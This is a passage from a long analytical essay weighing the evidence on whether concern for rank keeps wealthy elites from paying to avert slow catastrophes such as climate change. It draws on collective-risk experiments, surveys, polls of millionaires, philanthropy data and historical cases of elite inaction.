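Maxwell Burton-Chellew and co-authors also found in 2013 that inequality made success less likely. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) reports that 87 percent of groups with equal wealth succeeded in that experiment, compared with 62 percent of groups with unequal wealth. The success rate was considerably lower still when the poor players also faced a higher risk than the rich. In that version the rich gave a smaller share of their money, which both the status argument and plain self-interest predict.

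Waichman and colleagues then ran a larger experiment that challenged the earlier findings. They had 510 students at two German universities play in groups of six with a target of €120. A group that missed the target faced a two-in-three chance of a partial loss. Players in the equal groups had €40 each and stood to lose 75 percent of what they kept. In the other groups, players differed in wealth (€48 or €32), in the share of their money at risk (60 or 90 percent), or in both.

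The equal groups did worst, succeeding 8 times out of 21. Groups with unequal wealth succeeded 12 times out of 21, those with unequal losses 14 times out of 21, and those with both kinds of inequality 13 times out of 22. Only the gap between the equal groups and those with unequal losses gave much evidence that inequality made a difference, and that evidence was borderline. The results make it hard to maintain that inequality reliably ruins cooperation, though they don't establish that it helps.

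The groups with both kinds of inequality come closest to the situation in the status argument. The rich started with €48 and stood to lose 60 percent of what they kept, while the poor started with €32 and stood to lose 90 percent. If nobody paid and the loss struck, the rich would be left with €19.20 and the poor with €3.20, so the rich would still be €16 ahead, as they were at the start. If everyone gave half their money and the group reached its target, the rich would have €24 and the poor €16, which would halve the lead to €8.

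The rich players also had a financial reason to refuse. Each could expect €28.80 if nobody paid, compared with €24 if everyone gave half. Yet more than half of these groups reached the target, and in those that did, the rich paid 60 percent of the total, in proportion to their wealth. This is evidence against a strong concern for rank among these students, and equally against simple selfishness. Most of them probably thought it fair to pay in proportion. Some may also have paid the last few euros because the group was already close to the target. Perhaps the nine groups that failed contained the players who cared most about money or rank.

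For *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues recruited 324 visitors, aged 11 to 73, at a fair in Barcelona. In the unequal groups, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. Every group, equal or unequal, reached the €120 target and avoided a 90 percent chance of losing everything. But players who started with €20 gave about 71 percent of their money, while those who started with €60 gave about 47 percent.

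The richest players gave twice as many euros as the poorest, although Futurism reported this result as evidence that people with more money were less likely to contribute. The richest couldn't match the share of their starting money that the poorest gave, because the rules limited each player to €4 a round, so someone who started with €60 could give at most two-thirds of it. They could still have given a good deal more than they did. Among the players with €60, those who firmly agreed that contributions should be proportional to wealth gave €2.60 a round, while the others gave €3.05.

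The richest players in Barcelona protected their position if people compare wealth by ratio, but not if they compare it by difference. The richest started with €40 more than the poorest and finished with about €26 more, so the difference shrank. The ratio grew, from three times as much money to more than five times as much.

The table shows how much players chose to give over the whole game, excluding payments the computer made for them. The percentages are shares of the money players had when they began making their own choices.

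| Experiment | Richer players | Poorer players |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, unequal groups that failed | €12.83 (32%) | €6.17 (22%) |
| Tavoni and colleagues, unequal groups that succeeded | about €20 (50%) | about €8 (29%) |
| Waichman and colleagues, successful groups with unequal wealth only | about €24 (51%) | about €16 (49%) |
| Vicens and colleagues, players starting with €60 and €20 | about €28 (47%) | about €14 (71%) |

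Richer players gave more euros in every row, and they gave a clearly smaller share of what they had only in Barcelona. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a more recent collective-risk experiment, also found that the poor contributed disproportionately. The claim that rich players give less is therefore true of some experiments if it refers to shares. Amounts matter for the status argument because a rich player who gives more euros than a poor one narrows the gap between them.

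*It's not just Charity* (Kempa, 2025) describes a newer study with Matthias Greiff in which almost 1,000 participants played in groups of four, with a 90 percent chance of losing everything if they missed the target. The players differed in wealth, and the poor could reduce emissions more cheaply. In the main version, the rich could act together by voting on whether to transfer part of their money to the poor. This raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points and left both rich and poor better off on average.

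A joint decision of this kind resembles a binding levy on the rich, so the result is consistent with the view that concern for rank matters. However, rich players who cared only about money also had a good reason to vote for transfers, because a euro given to a poor player bought more protection than a euro they spent themselves. Isolating the effect of rank would have required a version in which each rich player decided alone whether to make the same transfer.

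### When players can see wealth or rank

A generous player falls in the ranking by earnings but rises in the ranking by contribution. Whether competition for status encourages or discourages giving may depend on which ranking the players can see and care about.

In a 1995 paper, James Andreoni tested how ranking players by earnings affects contributions in a standard public-goods game, where each contribution benefits every member of the group equally but costs the contributor more than they get back. Some players played the usual game, some played for the same money but also saw how their earnings ranked, and some were paid only according to their rank. Players who saw their rank contributed less than those who didn't, and those paid by rank contributed least.

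Pay by rank discourages giving because everyone gains equally from a contribution but only the contributor bears the cost, so contributing always means falling behind. The groups that only saw their rank are more informative, because rank didn't affect their pay. But players could also see from the ranking that the top earners had given least, so a player who cared only about money could have learned to give less.

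A much larger experiment by Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), varied whether players could see one another's wealth. The 1,462 participants played in 80 sessions of about 17 people, and each player started connected to about five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player could either keep their money or cooperate, which cost 50 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. Some players could also drop neighbours or add new ones.

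Players who want to be richer than their neighbours have an extra reason not to cooperate in this game. With five neighbours, cooperating costs a player 250 units and makes the average neighbour 100 units richer. For a player with a γ of 0.5, the neighbours' gain is as bad as losing another 50 units. The calculation is the same whether or not players can see their neighbours' wealth, but those who see it on the screen are more likely to think about it.

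Making wealth visible reduced the cooperation rate by about 21 percentage points, and players in those sessions ended up poorer on average. Starting inequality had no detectable effect on cooperation. Gächter (2015), in a commentary on the experiment, describes people seeing wealth inequality and then cooperating less. This description is slightly misleading, because visibility reduced cooperation to a similar degree in sessions where everyone started with equal wealth.

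Inequality did change who cooperated. In highly unequal sessions with visible wealth, players who were richer than their neighbours had about half the odds of cooperating that other players had. In sessions that began equal, the richer players were more likely to cooperate. The pattern disappeared when wealth was invisible, which would be unexpected if the richer players in the unequal sessions were simply habitual defectors who had become richer by refusing to cooperate.

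This is some of the best experimental evidence that comparing wealth can discourage people from helping one another, but Nishi and colleagues do not establish why. Visible wealth may make people think about status, see the game as a contest or fear coming last. Hirokazu Shirado, a co-author, told the Yale Daily News that they didn't know why people defected more, and suggested that players might find the inequality unfair. The newspaper also reported that cash bonuses went to whoever finished with the most money. If so, players had a financial reason to compete. The published paper says only that each player's units were converted into money.

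Ranking people by contribution can have the opposite effect. In 2010, John Duffy and Tatiana Kornienko published an experiment in which players divided money between themselves and someone else. Duffy and Kornienko ranked some players by how much they gave away and others by how much they kept. The first group gave more than the second.

Making gifts visible can also be enough on its own to increase giving. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which groups of six students could give money to a climate fund. The researchers doubled the money and spent it on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Players gave substantially more when they gave publicly, under a pseudonym, than when they gave anonymously. But the same players also took part in a separate game, where they chose whether to help one another and could recognise each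 other's pseudonyms. A good reputation could earn a player money there, so even an entirely selfish player might have given more in public.

These experiments cast doubt on the premise that people lose rank by paying. That premise is true if people mainly see and admire earnings, but it may be false if they see who paid. The two effects could also cancel out, since someone who gives away a fortune may gain about as much rank for giving as they lose for having less wealth.

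### How far the results apply to elites

The "rich" players in these games were mostly students who, for less than an hour, had a little more money than the others (€48 rather than €32, for example). They had no reputation for wealth to defend and would probably never see the other players again. If people care mainly about comparisons with friends, colleagues and relatives, these games understate the effect of rank, perhaps by a lot.

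Handing out wealth at random also removes any difference between people who get rich and people who don't. In a 2011 experiment, Nisvan Erkal, Lata Gangadharan and Nikos Nikiforakis had players earn money in a contest and then let them give some of it to others in their group. Those who came first were less likely to give than those who came second. This difference disappeared when luck determined the earnings. One possible reason is that less generous people had tried harder to win. If something similar happens in business and politics, elites may be less willing to pay than students who were handed €48. That would not show that elites care more about rank, because they might just care less about other people.

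The threat in these games is also very unlike a slow catastrophe. In the Barcelona experiment, players took an average of 82 seconds to make all ten decisions. They knew exactly how much would prevent the loss, saw what everyone had given and learned the outcome immediately. Governments dealing with climate change know none of this as precisely, and many of the people who pay today will die before the worst damage occurs. Success in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that people would cooperate to prevent a slow catastrophe, though players who fail under these favourable conditions would presumably do no better in harder ones.

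The direction of the effects in these games seems more likely to hold outside the lab than their size. People are more willing to pay when they have reason to think others will pay too, and less willing when the loss threatens someone else more than it threatens them. Both findings can be explained without assuming that players care about rank, and few of these games vary a player's rank without also varying their earnings.

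### An experiment that could isolate concern for rank

A better experiment would recruit wealthy people who already know one another and compare themselves with each other, such as members of a business association, and repeat the procedure with groups of less wealthy colleagues. Each participant would receive a random sum between €2,000 and €3,000. Everyone in the group would then lose €1,000 unless one member, drawn by lot, paid to prevent it. Nobody else could contribute, so there would be no opportunity to free-ride.

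Before the draw, participants would write down the most they would pay. A computer would then pick a price at random between zero and €2,000. If the price was no higher than the chosen member's limit, that member would pay it and nobody would lose the €1,000. If it was higher, nobody would pay and everyone would lose the €1,000. Participants would gain nothing by understating their limit, because it affects whether they pay but not the price. They would also state the highest price they would accept if every member had to pay it, and a coin toss would decide which of the two rules applied.

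Different motives would lead to different answers:

| What a person cares about | Most they would pay alone | Largest levy they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own money | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Their own money and, to some extent, other people's | more than €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Their own money and their rank, with γ = 0.5 | €500 | €1,000 |

Someone who was both generous and concerned about rank might answer €1,000 to both questions and look selfish. To detect this, the researchers could tell some groups in advance that every member would get a list of everyone's final earnings. Lower lone payments in those groups would suggest that people were worried about their visible rank. However, the list would often reveal who had paid, because when one member had prevented the loss, only that member could end up with less than €2,000. The hope of being admired for paying might therefore raise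 offers. If offers fell anyway, that would be stronger evidence of concern about rank, but if they didn't fall, the result would be hard to interpret. Other groups would instead get a list of what each member had offered to pay, which would show how much the chance of admiration raised offers.

Participants might also offer little when paying alone because they resent paying for other people's benefit. The researchers could check this by replacing the other members with strangers of similar wealth in another city. Participants should resent paying for strangers at least as much, but would have much less reason to compare themselves with strangers. If wealthy participants offered much less to protect themselves and their peers than to protect themselves and strangers, concern for rank would be the most likely reason, since most people are more generous to those they know.

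## Checking the argument against surveys, policy views and giving

Players in the laboratory games could lose only a few dozen euros. Surveys and donation records cover real fortunes and a real threat, but researchers have much less control over what else differs between people. If concern for rank leads the wealthy to neglect slow catastrophes, it should show in how much they worry about climate change, which policies they support and where they give their money.

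### Concern for the environment when others get richer

*Keeping Up at the Planet's Expense* (Akay and Kartal, 2026) examines whether people worry less about the environment when others like them earn more. It uses the German survey that Ferrer-i-Carbonell used to study life satisfaction. The data, from 2000 to 2020, contain 381,763 observations, each of one person in one year. Respondents said whether they were very, somewhat or not at all concerned about environmental protection and, from 2009, about climate change. Akay and Kartal counted only those who were "very concerned", which was 29 percent of answers about the environment and 33 percent about the climate.

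The survey doesn't record whom people compare themselves with, so Akay and Kartal had to guess. They grouped respondents by sex, age band, federal state and whether they had more or less than 12 years of education. The average group had about 177 members in a given year. They left out migrants, who may compare themselves with people in the country they came from. Their regressions use individual fixed effects, which compare each person only with the same person in other years, so a lifelong attachment to the Green party, for example, can't produce the result.

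People were less likely to be very concerned when their group's average income was higher. The table shows the change in that likelihood, in percentage points, associated with a 10 percent rise in the group's average income.

| Respondents | Very concerned about the environment | Very concerned about the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| The third who did worst relative to their group's average income | −0.4 | −0.9 |
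| The third who did best relative to it | −0.2 | −0.5 |

For all respondents together, the declines are about 1 percent of average concern about the environment and 2 percent of average concern about the climate. The estimate implies that if everyone else's income doubled, the share of people very concerned about the environment would fall from 29 percent to about 27 percent. A person's own income made no clear difference to either kind of concern.

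Akay and Kartal treat the contrast between own income and other people's income as a sign that relative standing matters. It is also a puzzle, because a person's standing improves when their own income rises. Suppose that

concern = a × ln(own income) + b × ln(own income / others' income) + other factors

The coefficient on own income is then a + b, and the coefficient on others' income is −b. For the environment, the estimates are 0.0025 and −0.0323, so b is about 0.032 and a is about −0.030. Having more money would have to reduce concern by almost exactly as much as moving up relative to other people increases it. The same coincidence would have to hold for the climate estimates.

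Errors in the data may explain it. People misreport their incomes from year to year, which pushes the estimated effect of their own income towards zero. Averaging over a large group removes much of this error from others' income. But the group average may also reflect something other than status. Someone who turns 31 moves into an older and usually better-paid group, at an age when a career or a mortgage may crowd out other worries. Akay and Kartal control for many such changes, including the number and ages of children, but say they have not established causation. When they used people's income rank within the group, those who ranked higher were more likely to be very concerned, which gives some support to the status reading.

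Even if the status reading is right, the result does not apply especially to elites. The link between others' income and lower concern about the environment is about half as strong among people who are well ahead of their group as among those who are well behind. It is also weaker among people who are older, better educated or more interested in politics, and members of an elite tend to be all three. For people with more than 12 years of education, a 10 percent rise in others' income goes with a fall of only 0.13 percentage points in the chance of high concern. Political leanings could strengthen the link in some elites, because it was close to zero among left-leaning Germans and much stronger among right-leaning ones.

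A billionaire who mostly meets richer billionaires might still feel left behind. Skylark and Callan (2021), in *Personal relative deprivation and pro-environmental intentions*, measured that feeling directly. They asked people, for example, how far they agreed that they felt deprived when they compared their possessions with those of similar people. They also asked how likely people were to do 12 things for the environment over the next year, such as buying products with less packaging. In all three samples, two American and one British, with 1,140 people in total, those who felt more deprived intended to do less. The correlation across the samples was about −0.17, so felt deprivation accounts for roughly 3 percent of the variation in intentions. After Skylark and Callan controlled for income, education, age, sex and perceived social class, the link remained clear only in the first sample,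 the only one whose analysis they had not planned in advance.

Akay and Kartal report that Li and Chen (2018) found that people in China with lower relative socioeconomic status were less concerned about the environment, while the results for absolute income were mixed. In *Social Class and Private-Sphere Green Behavior in China*, Niu, Lu and Fan (2023) found that people who placed themselves higher in the class hierarchy did more for the environment in their private lives. They suggest that green behaviour may signal status, because it shows that a person is able to make the sacrifice.

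These studies all found that people who are behind, or feel behind, care less about the environment. The status argument depends on a different claim, that people at the top neglect the environment to protect their position. The international comparison *Environment or economy?* comes closer to supporting that claim, because it found that people who placed themselves higher on a ten-step income scale gave the environment lower priority. But the scale measures income relative to the whole country rather than to peers, and people near the top might put the economy first simply because they own more of it.

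### What wealthy people want from policy

The best-known survey of rich Americans' political views is small and old. In 2011 Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was about $7.5 million, and published the results in 2013. Eighty-seven percent of the respondents called budget deficits a very important problem, while only 16 percent said the same of climate change. The respondents were also unusually well placed to act on their opinions, since about half had recently contacted a member of Congress.

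The wealthy respondents' worry about deficits suggests that rich people can take a slow-building problem seriously, at least when they expect to pay for it. They also favoured more public spending on infrastructure and scientific research, so they did not object to public goods in general. But only 41 percent said they would pay higher taxes to give everyone health coverage, compared with 59 percent of the general public. Ordinary self-interest predicts that gap, since the rich would pay more and already have insurance. Concern for rank does not, because a tax on all the wealthy leaves their ranking among themselves unchanged.

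In *Polarization of the Rich*, the political scientist Zacher describes how the affluent have also shifted their allegiance to the Democratic Party. That party takes climate change more seriously than the Republicans do, so the same interviews might well produce a figure higher than 16 percent today.

In a newer survey, Nielsen, Bauer and colleagues recruited 4,003 participants in Denmark, India, Nigeria and the United States, half of them from the top tenth of earners in their country. The University of Cambridge reports that these high earners were more likely than the others to support certain climate policies, such as taxing red meat, charging more for electricity at peak times and subsidising the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers found that support varied considerably between countries. High earners are not an elite, however. An American needed an income of $130,000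 to count as a high earner, and an Indian needed the equivalent of only about $15,000 after adjusting for prices.

High earners can support all the policies in that list at little personal cost. A steak tax or a higher evening electricity price takes a larger share of a small income than of a large one, and a subsidy does not require anybody to consume less. Taxes on private jets or large houses would be a stronger test of high earners' willingness to pay.

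In *Perceived plasticity of climate-relevant behaviors and policy support*, Nielsen, Dablander and colleagues asked the same participants how likely they were to change their own behaviour within a year or two. High earners thought themselves more likely to make certain green investments and to eat less red meat, though the pattern differed between countries. Earlier European studies they review found that wealthier people were keener to buy low-carbon technology but less willing to cut back. A wish to protect their status would explain this, since an electric car is more likely to impress the neighbours than a cold house is, but a wish to stay warm would explain the reluctance to cut back just as well.

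Interviews with wealthy people in Britain favour the second explanation. *Climate change and wealth* (Moorcroft, Hampton and Whitmarsh, 2025) found that the interviewees knew a good deal about climate change and could adopt new technology quickly, but had little motivation to consume less, which they associated with sacrificing their lifestyle and losing well-being. Those are mostly complaints about absolute consumption, although people who worried about their rank might well describe that worry as a matter of comfort.

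Polls of millionaires have found far more support for taxes than the Chicago interviews did. In a YouGov poll described by Fortune (2024), 59 percent of Americans with over $1 million, not counting their homes, supported a tax of at least 2 percent a year on billionaires' wealth. Chuck Collins wrote in Fortune (2024) that 75 percent of millionaires in an earlier poll of G20 countries supported such a tax. Patriotic Millionaires, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, commissioned both polls.

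Someone with $2 million who votes to tax billionaires is voting to tax other people. If they compare themselves with billionaires at all, the tax also improves their relative position. Both a selfish person and a status-seeker would therefore support it, so such support is weak evidence of what millionaires would themselves be willing to pay. Mother Jones' *Global Millionaires Say Yes to Taxing Extreme Wealth, Poll Finds* adds that the millionaires in one such poll may not be rich enough by American standards to matter.

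The latest poll for the same group, Survation's *Survey of G20 Millionaires* (2026), did ask about the respondents' own money. It surveyed 3,900 millionaires online between December 2025 and January 2026. Fifty-seven percent would support a higher tax on their own investable assets if the revenue paid for better public services, help with the cost of living and a more stable economy, while 24 percent would oppose it. A 2 percent tax on multimillionaires and billionaires had 63 percent support. So most respondents were apparently willing to be taxed, and support was only slightly lower when the question was about their own wealth.

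The order of the questions probably increased support for taxing extreme wealth. Respondents answered several questions about whether the very rich buy political influence and damage democracy before they reached the ones about tax. Frank's survey on the estate tax found that a reminder of the consequences could reverse the majority, so a poll that opens with the harms of extreme wealth may exaggerate support for taxing it. Survation also did not weight the answers to make them representative of millionaires. When asked how much wealth was harmful, respondents most often chose more than $250 million, and only 13 percent chose $10 million or less.

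None of these polls included a question about how much a millionaire would pay if no one else did, so they can't show whether people would accept a larger levy if others paid too. But they count against the idea that wealthy people reject any payment that would reduce their wealth. In a German survey, *The carbon perception gap in actual and ideal carbon footprints* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), every wealth group, including the wealthiest, wanted a world where richer people emit less than poorer ones. That would reverse the present pattern, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to endorse it.

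### Giving to climate and catastrophic risks

Donations are harder to fake than stated views. ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate giving, estimates in *Funding trends 2026* (2026) that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to efforts to limit climate change. It puts this at about 2.1 percent of all philanthropy, the first time the share has passed 2 percent.

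The true share may be lower. Beasley (2023) reported that ClimateWorks put worldwide giving at $811 billion in 2022. If the total has not fallen since, the low end of the 2024 range would be at most 1.4 percent.

Climate change threatens nearly everyone but gets only 2 percent of what people give away. This small share doesn't support the argument that status keeps the rich from paying, because giving $10 million to an opera house lowers a donor's wealth by as much as giving $10 million for solar power. The loss of rank in wealth is the same, so it can't explain why donors prefer one to the other.

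Prestige could explain the choice, since a donor's name can go on an opera house but not on a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide emissions. If so, the problem is that climate gifts earn too little status, rather than that giving lowers a donor's rank, and publicity might help more than a tax. Donors may also doubt that their gifts can influence something as large as the climate, or they may simply prefer to support opera.

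Giving to climate change mitigation has grown too quickly for a fixed feature of human nature, such as concern for rank, to determine its level. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports that foundations gave $6 billion in 2024, more than double the 2020 figure and 30 percent more than in 2023. Early signs suggest that giving held steady or rose again in 2025.

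A small number of donors supply a large part of climate giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that one advisory group, the Climate Leadership Initiative, helped 77 families give $4.1 billion over four years, or about $1 billion a year. All individual climate gifts of $50,000 or more in 2022 totaled between $200 million and $1.5 billion, which was 1 to 1.8 percent of large individual gifts to all causes. The two figures may not cover the same money, because families often give through foundations, but they suggest that a few dozen families can noticeably change the total.

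Those donors include people whom critics cite as examples of status competition. Jeff Bezos, criticized for his yachts and Venice wedding, pledged $10 billion to the Bezos Earth Fund in 2020, 200 times what the wedding cost. *‘Philanthropy can’t do it alone’ says Gates Foundation*, an AgFunderNews article on adapting to climate change, reports that the foundation committed $1.4 billion to help small farmers between 2022 and 2025. Kempf could reply that billionaires compete over foundations as well as yachts, but that competition would then be paying for climate protection rather than preventing it.

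Other catastrophic risks receive far less philanthropic funding than climate change. In 2023 Christian Ruhl, of the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimated that philanthropic spending on reducing the risk of nuclear war fell from about $47 million a year to about $32 million after the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. Even the higher figure is less than 0.5% of the lowest estimate for climate. Research on engineered pandemics and on the risks of advanced AI also depends heavily on a few donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

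This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if donors cared mainly about rank. A nuclear war would destroy the fortunes of the rich and probably their ranking among themselves, while climate change is expected to do more harm to the poor. Donors who mainly wanted to protect their position should therefore worry more about nuclear war. They may have concluded that private money can do little about weapons that governments control but can pay for many climate projects. Beliefs about what a gift can achieve seem to explain more of the pattern than rank does.

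### Whether inequality makes the rich less generous

Some psychologists have argued that rich people give less when the gap between rich and poor is wide. In a 2015 paper, Stéphane Côté, Julian House and Robb Willer analysed a survey in which 1,498 Americans received raffle tickets and could give some to a stranger. People with higher incomes gave away fewer tickets than people with lower incomes in the most unequal states, but more in the least unequal states.

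Côté and co-authors then ran an experiment in which 704 people read that their home state was either very unequal or fairly equal. Higher earners were less generous than lower earners only among people who had read that their state was very unequal. The researchers suggested that inequality makes the well-off feel entitled to what they have. The richer players in Nishi and colleagues' network game behaved in line with this finding, at least in the sessions where inequality was high and visible.

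Stefan Schmukle, Martin Korndörfer and Boris Egloff looked for the same pattern in three other data sets, two of them much larger, and reported in 2019 that inequality did not change the relationship between income and generosity in any of them. The data covered donations by 27,714 American households, choices by 1,334 Germans in a game about sharing money, and volunteering by 30,985 people in 30 countries. The volunteering data are particularly strong evidence against the pattern, because inequality varies much more between countries than between American states.

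Schmukle and co-authors did not repeat the experiment in which people read about their state, so that result could still be correct. But it would apply to how people behave just after reading about inequality, which is much narrower than a general tendency among the rich in unequal societies. The larger samples are more convincing evidence about everyday giving, but they include very few people rich enough to count as an elite, so they can't rule out an effect at the very top.

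### Inequality, status spending and the environment

The epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued in *The Spirit Level* (2009) that rich countries with more inequality have more health and social problems. In their 2024 *Nature* article, *Why the world cannot afford the rich*, they argue that inequality also harms the environment. In their account, inequality makes people more anxious about how others see them, anxious people buy more goods that display status, and producing those goods uses energy and materials. They report that more unequal countries spend a larger share of national income on advertising and do worse on an index of environmental performance.

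Some independent evidence supports the first part of this chain. Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown reported in 2015 that people in more unequal American states made relatively more Google searches for designer brands and expensive jewellery. The searches don't show what people bought, and some of the searchers may have been looking for cheap imitations. Bertrand and Morse's evidence is stronger because it measures spending. They found that American households spend more of their income where top incomes are higher.

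The link to the environment is weaker. Wilkinson and Pickett's index combines air pollution, recycling, the carbon emissions of the wealthy, progress towards the United Nations' development goals, and international cooperation. The wealthy have more to spend in an unequal country, so their emissions would probably be higher there even if nobody cared about status. The development goals also include reducing inequality itself, so part of the correlation is built into the index.

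Comparisons between rich countries also rest on very few cases. Peter Saunders, a sociologist who reanalysed *The Spirit Level* in 2010, argued that some of its correlations depended on a single unusual country, as the one for murder did on the United States. He argued that others mostly reflected the difference between Scandinavia and the English-speaking countries, which differ in much more than income. Wilkinson and Pickett replied that many of the same patterns appear among American states. That is a fair answer for health, but it does little to address the objection for recycling or treaties.

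Studies that follow emissions over time use more data and find a less uniform pattern. Nicole Grunewald and co-authors reported in 2017 that greater inequality went with higher emissions per person in richer countries but lower emissions in poorer ones, perhaps because very poor people in an unequal country can't afford fuel or electricity. Also in 2017, Andrew Jorgenson, Juliet Schor and Xiaorui Huang published a comparison of American states. Emissions were higher where the top tenth received a larger share of income, but emissions had no clear relationship with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole distribution. If status anxiety throughout society were the main cause, emissions should be related to the Gini coefficient too. The result fits better with a cause specific to the top, such as the consumption or political influence of the rich.

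Redistribution also has a direct effect on emissions, which may go the other way. Rich households emit more than poor ones, but they emit less for each dollar of income, because they save more and buy more services. Moving a dollar from a rich household to a poor one can therefore raise emissions. Lutz Sager calculated in 2019 that complete equality of income among American households would have raised the emissions from their consumption by about 2 percent, if people at each income level had kept the same spending habits. Equality would reduce emissions only if it changed those habits, by weakening the competition for status or by making climate policy easier to pass, and we can't determine from cross-country correlations whether it would.

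## Telling status concerns apart from other causes of elite inaction

An elite that watches a threat grow and does nothing may be protecting its rank, but it may also be protecting its property or power, planning an escape, waiting for somebody else to pay, or doubting that the threat is real. A historical case supports the status argument only if it contains something we would not expect under these other explanations. The elite must also have been able to decide the matter, as premise 4 requires.

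### How much elites decide

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of elite influence in 2014. They compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002 with the views of middle-income and high-income Americans. The views of high-income Americans helped predict whether a change was adopted. Once Gilens and Page accounted for those views and the positions of interest groups, the views of middle-income Americans made almost no difference.

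J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that the well-off and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. Where their majorities disagreed, the well-off got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent, a much smaller advantage than most accounts of the earlier paper suggest. But "well-off" here means the 90th percentile of income, so we can't learn much about billionaires from either result.

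Many ordinary Americans also don't treat climate change as a top priority. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, report that roughly 60 percent say they worry about global warming, but only about 35 percent call it a top national priority, compared with about 75 percent for the economy. Even if rich Americans stopped caring about rank, politicians would still face voters who want them to deal with something else first, though elites may have helped form those opinions. Premise 4 seems true of many delays and vetoes, but too strong as a general account of why societies fail to act.

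### Insulation from harm

Jared Diamond has done most to popularise the idea that elites fail to act because the harm doesn't reach them. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), he says that a group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to notice it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail. Concern for rank can explain only a failure to try, so cases where rulers did not see the danger or could not have averted it are not evidence for the status argument.

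Diamond contrasts insulated elites with the Dutch, many of whom live below sea level. Rich and poor live behind the same dikes, so both would drown if the dikes burst. After a flood in 1953 killed nearly 2,000 people, the country spent billions on new barriers.

If the rich care mainly about rank, a loss they share with the poor should not move them to act, yet the Dutch rich helped to pay. This is consistent with the status argument because they paid through taxes, which left their ranking among themselves much the same. The case doesn't fully support Diamond either, since Dutch engineers had warned for more than a decade before the flood that the dikes were too low, and the shared danger had not been enough to get them raised.

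Diamond describes the kings' insulation in two ways. In the Maya essay discussed earlier, the kings must have known about the damage but had little reason to care. In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, Diamond (2005) writes that they did not notice their subjects becoming malnourished, because other people brought them their food. Better information might have led them to act, but only if the second account is right.

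Gordon (2023), in *Climate Change Is Now Coming for the Elite*, uses this idea to predict that rich people will demand more public money and stronger policies, especially for adapting to the climate, as their own losses mount. Air conditioning and good healthcare mean they rarely die in heat waves, but they can't easily buy their way out of a snowless ski season or a house that nobody will insure. Federal climate policy weakened in 2025, even though fires destroyed much of Pacific Palisades, a wealthy part of Los Angeles, that January. But one fire is a poor test of the prediction, since the people who lost their homes were mostly not the people running the government.

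### Property and power

Reform can threaten an elite's income, as a carbon tax threatens an oil producer's. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that a threat to the elite's power matters more. An elite that was sure of keeping power could let the economy grow and take a share of the gains. Elites block change when it might also make them lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

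Suppose a ruler collects 10 a year, would collect 15 after industrialisation, and gets nothing if someone else takes over. If industrialisation would cut the ruler's chance of staying in power from 90 percent to 50 percent, expected income falls from 9 to 7.5, so the ruler blocks industrialisation. A more entrenched ruler, whose chance would fall only from 90 to 85 percent, can expect 12.75 and allows it. A ruler with strong competitors, whose chance would fall from 50 to 45 percent, also allows it, because 6.75 is better than 5. The rulers most likely to block change are therefore those who are fairly safe now but would not be afterwards.

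Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century, while elites in Britain, Germany and the United States did not. Russia's rulers changed their minds after losing the Crimean War, when falling behind had become dangerous too.

The British landowners are the most useful case for separating power from rank. Industrialisation reduced the value of their land and enriched manufacturers, so their relative wealth fell. They supported it anyway, and Acemoglu and Robinson think this was because the landowners kept political power. In their theory, rulers want power for the income it brings, so it doesn't need to assume that the landowners valued power as a form of rank, though one could argue that they did.

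It is hard to tell which elites were entrenched without looking at what happened next, which weakens the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson count the German aristocracy as entrenched, although they write that Germany experienced the revolutions of 1848 as intensely as Austria-Hungary did.

### Private escape

Some rich people prepare to escape a catastrophe rather than prevent it. The journalist Evan Osnos, who reported on them for *The New Yorker*, gives examples in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had eye surgery partly so that he would not depend on contact lenses if society broke down. A developer in Kansas turned a nuclear missile silo into underground apartments costing about $3 million each, and told Osnos he had sold all but his own.

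Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, dislikes plans to escape social unrest and asks people who have them how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. But a $3 million bunker protects its buyer, who would get only a tiny share of the benefit from spending the same money on reducing unrest or emissions. Someone with no interest in status could easily prefer the bunker.

In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, the media theorist Rushkoff (2022) finds something closer to a status motive. He met five very rich men, at least two of them billionaires, who wanted advice on surviving a disaster. He wondered whether they were playing a game to see whose plan was best, but decided they were serious. He thinks they had come to define winning as earning enough money to protect themselves from the damage they caused by earning it, and to leave everyone else behind. Wanting to leave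 others behind is a desire for relative position, but Rushkoff infers it from one conversation.

One of the men had nearly finished building a bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his guards after the disaster. He evidently did not expect his rank to survive. A billionaire's rank depends on banks, courts and police, and on guards who expect their wages to be worth something. People with this worry reject premise 2, so caring about rank should make them more eager to prevent a collapse.

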